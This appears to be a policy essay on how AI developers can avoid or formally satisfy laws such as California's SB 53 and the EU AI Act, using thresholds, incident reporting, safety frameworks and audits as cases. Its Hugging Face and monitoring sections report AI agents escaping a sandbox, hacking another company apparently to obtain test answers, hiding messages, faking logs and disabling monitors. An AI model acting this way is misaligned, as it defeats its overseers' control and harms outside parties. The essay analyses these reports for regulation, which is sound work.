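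Keeping a model in-house is usually honest design, because developers need to test and finish it before they sell it. It becomes avoidance if a company withholds a finished model to keep it out of public reports while relying on it to build everything else. An outsider would have trouble telling the two apart. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect that the models developers use internally will usually be more capable than the public ones, and may run with fewer safeguards. If they are right, the rule itself is badly drawn, because its public duties begin only at release, after the danger has begun.

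A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold of 10^26, is hard to judge. The developer may have wanted to escape the law, or it may have run out of money or data. A cluster of models just below the threshold, with very few just above it, would be better evidence of avoidance than any single model. Deliberately staying below the threshold may still serve the rule's purpose if the smaller model is less dangerous. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, raises this problem with Nvidia's response to American export controls. Nvidia designed a slower chip for China that fell below the limit, and regulators had to decide whether that fulfilled or undermined the rule's goals. The essay also cites research that used better algorithms to give smaller models abilities of frontier models. As that becomes easier, a developer can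 build a dangerous model below the threshold without trying to avoid the rule.

Now suppose the company sells Heron everywhere except the EU. This is an honest choice if it really stays out, but avoidance if it quietly tolerates a reseller that serves European users anyway. If it does stay out, European users don't get the product or face the risks of using it. But someone in another country can still use Heron to carry out a cyberattack that hits a European hospital, and a rule tied to the European market cannot remove that risk.

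The last case is a capable model derived from another. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Say that the company uses 10^13 tokens of Heron's output to train a model called Wren, which has 10^11 parameters:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below every threshold discussed so far. But Heron also had to generate the text, at about two operations per parameter per token:

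2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Under a recital to the AI Act, a model's training computation includes the generation of synthetic data, so Wren's total is 2.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. Under the counting rule in California's SB 53, as it stands in AGORA's archive, a fine-tuned copy of Heron inherits Heron's 3 × 10^26 operations. Wren probably does not inherit them, because it is a new model rather than a modified copy, and it stays below 10^26 even with the generated text included. Developers mostly distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, so Wren was probably not designed to avoid the rule. But if it keeps Heron's dangerous abilities, the rule has missed a model that its drafters would have wanted to cover.

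### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in how the law treats models used internally. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

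On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The statute has four categories of critical safety incident.

| What SB 53 requires a developer to report | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's parameters, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or injury | No known injury |
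| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Control arguably lost, but no known injury |
| Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

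The law's fourth category of incident, which covers deception, requires no injury. It excludes only deception during a test designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

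It has become easier since July to judge whether the models deceived OpenAI. That month, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Snow had given his reading more than two weeks before METR's report.

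The remaining obstacle is the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest element to satisfy, because an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. The state's reading is defensible, but it is not the only one the text allows.

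A developer has to decide by itself whether an incident meets the legal definition before the state hears about it. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to supply the facts that would show how serious an incident was, so the duty to report should not depend on already knowing them. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law use the same definition. California would have learned little even from a mandatory report, since the form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

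Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged its test to escape SB 53. The rule was narrow, and lawmakers had chosen much of that narrowness. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. This favours developers that reject the law's purpose. On the state's reading, they may lawfully keep a similar incident secret, while a company that volunteers the facts attracts more scrutiny.

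OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably miss an escape in which a different model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI had disclosed that escape a day before it accepted responsibility for the break-in.

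In early September, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They presented it as a supplement to legislation because they expected the technology to move faster than governments. That month, OpenAI backed California bills that would create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In Congress, a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to report incidents to the federal government and prepare responses that range from slowing a model to shutting it down (Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai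 kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026)).

### Declining the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

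The code is voluntary and declining it removes no legal duty, so neither company's decision let it avoid the law. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta still had to document its models, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and meet the Article 55 duties for any model with systemic risk. xAI had to find its own way to show compliance on transparency and copyright. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information.

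A company hostile to the rules might still prefer not to sign. A signatory has accepted specific measures, and the Commission can check whether it carries them out. With a non-signatory, the Commission first has to argue about what the Act's general wording requires.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching these duties. That power took effect on 2 August 2026, alongside its powers to demand information, evaluate models and order changes. The Act as adopted gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so a company that declined the code could lawfully take longer over its older models.

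The duty to report incidents also remains uncertain in the EU. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for serious incidents and said that reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI nevertheless did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and argues for interpreting the duty in light of its purpose.

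### The limits of registration

Guha and colleagues doubt that a register of frontier models, or of the companies that build them, would be harder to stay out of. A regulator first has to decide which models belong on it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. A model that fails a capability test at release may also pass it later, once someone fine-tunes it, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software.

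Someone must then check the entries. American sponsors of clinical trials must report their results in a federal database, and in one sample almost 55% of trials violated the reporting requirements. Officials could fine sponsors thousands of dollars a day for late reports but avoided doing so. New York's daily penalty for failing to register is smaller, so the comparison isn't encouraging.

A register has limits, though. Guha and colleagues worry partly about the number of models, noting that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 when they wrote. New York's thresholds cover only a handful of large companies, so the state can easily notice if one is missing from the register. It will have a harder time noticing a developer that deliberately stays just below the thresholds, because that developer has no entry to check.

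### Closing the gaps, and the cost in legal certainty

Lawmakers can write a rule's purpose into its definitions. Arnold and Llerena would tie incident reports to whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards, and let an agency work out the details. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. But a company cannot always tell in advance what an authority will find informative, and Guha and colleagues warn that highly subjective criteria lead to inconsistent enforcement. That is tolerable when the duty is to file a short confidential report, but would be much less so if a wrong guess could take a model off the market. Designing a definition around one dramatic event is also risky. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face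 breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

Tax law offers a different remedy, the general anti-avoidance clause. It lets an authority disregard an artificial arrangement that defeats a rule's purpose, if escaping the rule was one of the main reasons for the arrangement. The EU adopted such a clause for corporate tax in 2016. In an AI law, it could let a regulator treat two half-size training runs as one if the companies had always planned to merge the results. The regulator would have to prove that plan, which usually takes internal documents or a witness. The clause would also burden honest developers, because any company that stopped at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would need to be ready to explain why.

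Narrower clauses leave less room for doubt, and SB 53 already has two. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get below $500 million by moving its models into a subsidiary, and it counts later rounds of training, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting one large run into stages. But such clauses block only the methods of avoidance that their drafters foresaw.

Duties can also attach to the company instead of the model. Once a developer had trained one model above the threshold, its duties would cover everything it built, including Wren and a Heron that was never released. SB 53 takes this approach in part, since its framework duty falls on large developers. Most companies could easily tell whether they were covered, because a company knows its revenue and past training runs better than it knows what a new model will be able to do. The doubtful cases would be joint ventures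 and contractors that train models for others. However, company-level duties would burden harmless models and miss a small company with a dangerous one. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Better technical standards would remove some uncertainty. Yew and colleagues suggest specifying how to count computation when a developer spreads training across many sites, and having independent parties assess risks.

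A legislature can let regulators change the threshold at which a rule applies. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold without a new law, while California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature. Guha and colleagues expect that regulators will have to lower model-size thresholds quickly as small models improve. A developer that plans a training run months ahead could then be covered by the time the run ends. California's department has to consider how early developers can know whether the law applies to them, which is a reason not to change the threshold often. A regulator could announce a change in advance and keep the old threshold for runs already under way, but developers would then have a reason to start their largest runs before the new one took effect.

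## Compliance on paper

A developer covered by a rule can still try to satisfy it with documents alone. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its safety framework to test the model "appropriately" for its ability to help make biological weapons. It asks Heron 50 questions, gets no dangerous answer and publishes that result. Everything it published is true, and it may not have broken any law, but the public has learned very little about whether Heron could help someone make a weapon.

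### A standard that the company writes

California's SB 53 largely lets the developer decide how demanding its duties are. The statute lists the subjects that a safety framework must cover, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk or a minimum amount of testing. When a new model is ready, the developer also uses tests it chose to judge whether the model has reached the level at which the framework calls for extra safeguards. The Attorney General may disagree later, but customers will already be using the model by then.

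The developer can also change the framework without anyone's consent. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The developer can therefore lawfully drop an inconvenient promise before breaking it, as long as it gives a reason.

The law punishes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, which makes precise promises risky. A company that promises 500 test attempts for each type of weapon breaks its word if it runs 400, but it could hardly break a promise to test "appropriately". Even a sincere company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vaguer wording. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" discourages vagueness, though someone will have to decide how much detail is enough.

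### When a document is evidence

The economist Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that employers would pay more for a degree even if it taught nothing useful, because able students find a degree easier to get. If the difference is large enough, only able students will bother, and the employer can infer ability from the degree.

The same reasoning applies to safety documents. Let B be what a company gains when regulators and customers believe that it is careful. Producing the evidence costs a sincere company c₁ and an insincere one c₂. The evidence separates the two when

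c₁ ≤ B < c₂

Suppose a company gains $50 million from being believed. A well-written framework costs perhaps $1 million, so sincere and insincere companies both publish one, and a reader can't tell them apart. Suppose instead that the evidence is a three-month delay for testing before release. A sincere company would have waited anyway, so the delay costs it almost nothing extra. An insincere company would lose $200 million in sales to gain $50 million, so it doesn't wait.

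If a large government contract depended on the delay, B might rise to $300 million and the insincere company would wait as well. Outsiders could then no longer tell from the delay which company is sincere. That is still a good outcome for the rule, because even a company that doesn't care about safety would delay its release. But the insincere company will do only the part that outsiders can see, and it could spend the three months on something other than testing.

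Suppose that 70% of developers are sincere. If every developer, sincere or not, can produce a framework, then seeing one leaves the probability that its developer is sincere at 70%, and only a missing framework would change that estimate.

Next, add a check in which an examiner asks each model for dangerous help 50 times and passes it if it refuses every time. Sincere developers have worked on their models until they give such help once in 1,000 attempts. Insincere developers have stopped at once in 100. If the attempts are independent, 0.999^50, or 95%, of the sincere developers pass, along with 0.99^50, or 60%, of the insincere ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a developer that passes is sincere is

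(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.665 / 0.845 = 79%

A pass therefore raises the estimated chance that the developer is sincere by only nine points, whereas a failure raises the chance that it is insincere by 47 points, from 30% to 77%.

The examiner can make a pass worth more by asking more often.

| Attempts | Sincere developers that pass | Insincere developers that pass | Chance that a developer that passes is sincere |
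|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | 93% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | 99.5% |

The longer test also fails four in ten sincere developers, because even a carefully built model occasionally makes a mistake. An authority could let these developers fix their models and try again. But when the developer sets the number of attempts in its own framework, an insincere one will pick 50 or fewer, and a sincere one that fears a false alarm may do the same. The figures also assume that the developer didn't prepare its model for the test questions. If it did, even 500 attempts may prove nothing, which is one reason for outside verification.

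### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation under SB 53 depended on the meaning of a company's own words. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. In effect, OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm.

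OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken the law as well as its own commitment.

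OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

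Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the finding about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies while it develops better tests.

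The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation is public. OpenAI's reading may be the one its drafters intended, since requiring extra protection against a model that acts against its developer makes most sense if the model can act alone for a long time. But OpenAI wrote the condition, interpreted it when a product was ready to ship, and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. A company acting in bad faith could have given the same defence, so the defence is weak evidence of good faith.

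Under contract law, a court may interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it, since that party could have written it more clearly. If SB 53 worked this way, a developer would have had to apply the safeguards or amend the framework before release. It would then gain nothing from ambiguity, but it might respond by promising less. To prevent that, the law would also have to set minimum contents for a framework.

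The allegation also showed how little SB 53 requires. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called a violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first lawsuit by a state over that year's AI cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The case centers on the July break-in at Hugging Face, but much of it concerns what OpenAI had told the public beforehand.

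The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources.

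OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. The state says OpenAI had claimed to watch its agents constantly. If it had, it should have noticed an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of them. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

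A word like "monitoring" can cover very different practices. METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain the models with written instructions (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer could therefore truthfully write that it monitors every run even when its agents disable the monitor.

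### The alleged obstruction

California Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) describes it as part of a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, alongside broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI thwarted the inquiry by supplying only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

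If that is accurate, OpenAI answered a demand for evidence mostly with documents it had written for outsiders. A company can have legitimate reasons to withhold material, such as legal privilege or an unfixed security flaw. A judge can examine those reasons, but outsiders reading the complaint have only the state's description of what it received.

The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. This matters because employees are among the few people who can compare a company's framework with what it does. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a developer that violates their rights and recover their legal costs. This protects employees who speak up, but it may not reassure those who fear that doing so would hurt their careers in a small industry.

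OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so, and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Since July, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

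Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems, which is a fair reason to question whether the state chose its target fairly. But this doesn't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people, since a company can have the same problem as its competitors and still have misdescribed how well it was handling its own part.

### Why the state used older laws

The state makes two claims, neither of them directly under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The "unlawful" part of that law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could use breaches of SB 53 to support this claim. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

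The older laws have advantages for a state that suspects a company of complying only on paper. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but under the Unfair Competition Law the state can win a fraud claim by showing that the public was likely to be deceived, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. A state official also said in August that the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's threshold for a report, a threshold that public nuisance law does not have.

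Fraud would be hard to prove against a developer that had promised nothing about its safety, because the claim needs an assurance that can be compared with the facts. Vague boasts may not be enough, since courts often dismiss them as sales talk on which no reasonable customer relies. A nuisance claim requires no promise, so it would apply equally to a developer that openly despised safety rules, if the state could show that the developer's testing interfered unreasonably with the public.

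California wants the court to order safer development and testing, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the total depends on what counts as one violation. California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more to the company than any of these sums.

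No court has yet ruled on either claim, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

### The price of candour

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But the figure is OpenAI's own count, and not all of the incidents are confirmed cyberattacks.

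The number of incidents a company records depends on how much it monitors as well as how often it fails. Suppose one developer monitors 90% of its agents' activity and loses control 100 times, while another monitors 20% and loses control 200 times. If incidents are spread evenly across all activity, the first discovers 90 and the second 40. The second looks safer even though it loses control twice as often. If developers that record more incidents are sued more, developers will learn to monitor less.

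A separate lawsuit raises the same difficulty about warnings. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sought an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

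It is reasonable for these lawsuits to hold companies to what they say they know, but they could encourage developers that regard the risks as fantasy to keep saying so and worried developers to say less. A law can reduce this problem by requiring every developer to disclose the same facts and by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself. SB 53 does this only partly, because it requires developers to report so few incidents.

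### Scoring companies against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards into a detailed scoring rubric. They then scored 16 companies on their public disclosures.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

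A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. A company could protect its weights well and publish nothing about it, partly because describing the protection would help a thief. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. OpenAI's first place fits this reading, because a year later its agents escaped from a test environment and California accused it of overstating its safeguards. The high score doesn't refute the state's allegation, since a company can publish a lot about its safety work and still do parts of it badly.

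In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) graded what 12 companies promised in their frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice found in each framework would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

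Those gaps are where a precise promise would constrain a company most, since a company that states no acceptable level of risk can't be shown to have exceeded it. The low scores could reflect insincerity, but they could also reflect a young field in which nobody knows how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The criteria came from industries with decades of accident data.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies for its *AI Safety Index* in the summer of 2025. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. The institute takes a side in the debate, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement. The finding about testing is easier to check because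 it concerns whether a company reported such tests.

None of these scores shows what share of companies is sincere. They measure documents, which insincere companies can also produce, and the researchers had no power to inspect records or repeat tests.

### Pledges that a company can withdraw

In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

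The original pledge seemed credible because a leading developer that paused could lose its position. But Anthropic could withdraw the pledge at any time, so it committed the company to much less than it seemed to. An insincere developer could have made the same promise in 2023, taken the credit, and dropped it when keeping it would have meant pausing. The change doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere, but it does show that outsiders should not have treated the pledge as binding.

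There is a serious argument for Anthropic's new position. If one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, it may lose its influence without making anyone safer. A company that expects to break an unconditional pledge is also more honest if it says so in advance. But a pledge to pause only when the company has a comfortable lead will rarely require it to give up much, and it doesn't apply in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

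The White House accord of September 2026 asks for more visible steps, including an outside auditor. But NPR points out that the agreement is nonbinding, so a company that intended to change nothing could sign it as easily as one that intended to comply. The signature alone should therefore barely change an estimate of the company's sincerity.

The companies' later promise to hire that auditor by the end of 2026 is more useful, because everyone will be able to see if a company has no auditor on 1 January 2027. But the sincerity of a company that has hired one will still depend on what the auditor may examine and publish.

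California's lawsuit suggests how such an accord could gain legal force. A company that tells customers it has the promised controls is making a factual claim, and a state could sue if that claim is misleading. But a company could avoid this risk by saying as little as possible about how it carries out its promises. Liability for false assurances therefore works best when the law also requires companies to give assurances that are specific enough to be shown true or false.

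### The case for self-written standards

Standards that developers write for themselves can change much faster than statutes. On 16 September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents and said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported. California had still not changed its definition of a reportable incident, which had failed to cover the hack. Developers also see new capabilities before any regulator does, so they can add tests for them before a legislature has heard of the problem.

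Companies can loosen self-written standards as quickly as they can tighten them. Anthropic could weaken its pause pledge as easily as OpenAI could widen its disclosures. The protection these standards give therefore depends on how much the company already wants to be safe.

Publishing safety documents puts some constraint on even an insincere company. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. The documents did not prove a violation, but they allowed a small outside group to ask OpenAI a specific question and get an answer on the record. Because of SB 53, OpenAI had to defend its compliance with the law and could not dismiss the complaint as a disagreement about its own policy.

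This works only when the promise is specific and some evidence of conduct is public. Outsiders could compare the GPT-5.3-Codex framework with the release report because the disputed safeguards were due before the model's release. They could not check OpenAI's internal tests in July in the same way. A broken promise is much less likely to come to light when the company controls all the evidence. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

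Lawmakers could make paper compliance harder while keeping much of the flexibility. A statute could set a minimum number and type of tests, let developers add others, and require them to state in advance which result would trigger which safeguard. It could also let developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but limit any weakened version to models whose training starts after publication. Heron's developer could then no longer delete a promise as soon as keeping it became expensive. This restriction would sometimes hold a sincere company to a test that had proved useless, so an authority would need the power to grant exceptions, and any company that wanted to escape a promise would also apply for one.

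## Audits that the audited company can influence

An outside auditor can compare a company's safety documents with its conduct, which readers of those documents cannot do. But the company may choose and pay the auditor, decide which models, records and employees the auditor sees, and set the test date and the number of test cases.

Heron's developer could influence its audit without committing fraud. It could hire an examiner known for being easy to work with, provide the public version of the model for two weeks, and agree on 100 test cases. The examiner could then honestly report finding nothing alarming. For a developer that rejects the rule's purpose, such an audit is less trouble than refusing one and much safer than forging one.

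### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visit each plant in three seasons, measure pollutants in its water and air, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor.

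That system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

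Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one for the two audit years, 2009 and 2010. The new system changed four things:

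- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

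Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine particles and droplets in the air), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported readings just below the limit for 73% of the plants, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

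| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Reported compliance minus measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

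About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made the cuts and many still exceeded the limits. The regulator usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom when it was only slightly too high. In Becker's terms, honest audits raised the detection probability, p, and plants responded where the sanction, S, was also large.

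The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this compares different years rather than randomly chosen groups. Two years may also be too short for auditors and colleges to learn to collude.

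The new system was also limited in dealing with unwilling companies, because it made no clear difference to the share of plants that submitted no audit. That share was between 26% and 36% in each group every year. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, but others risked the penalty.

Gujarat adopted much of the new system. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work.

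### Who hires the AI auditor

Evaluators of frontier AI work under conditions that resemble Gujarat's old system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most of the evaluators' funding comes from donors and AI companies. Each evaluator negotiates a confidential contract with the developer, which has considerable influence over when the work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

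| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, which treated reviews as a formality |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
| Frontier AI, early 2026 | The developer | Donors and the developer | No official body |

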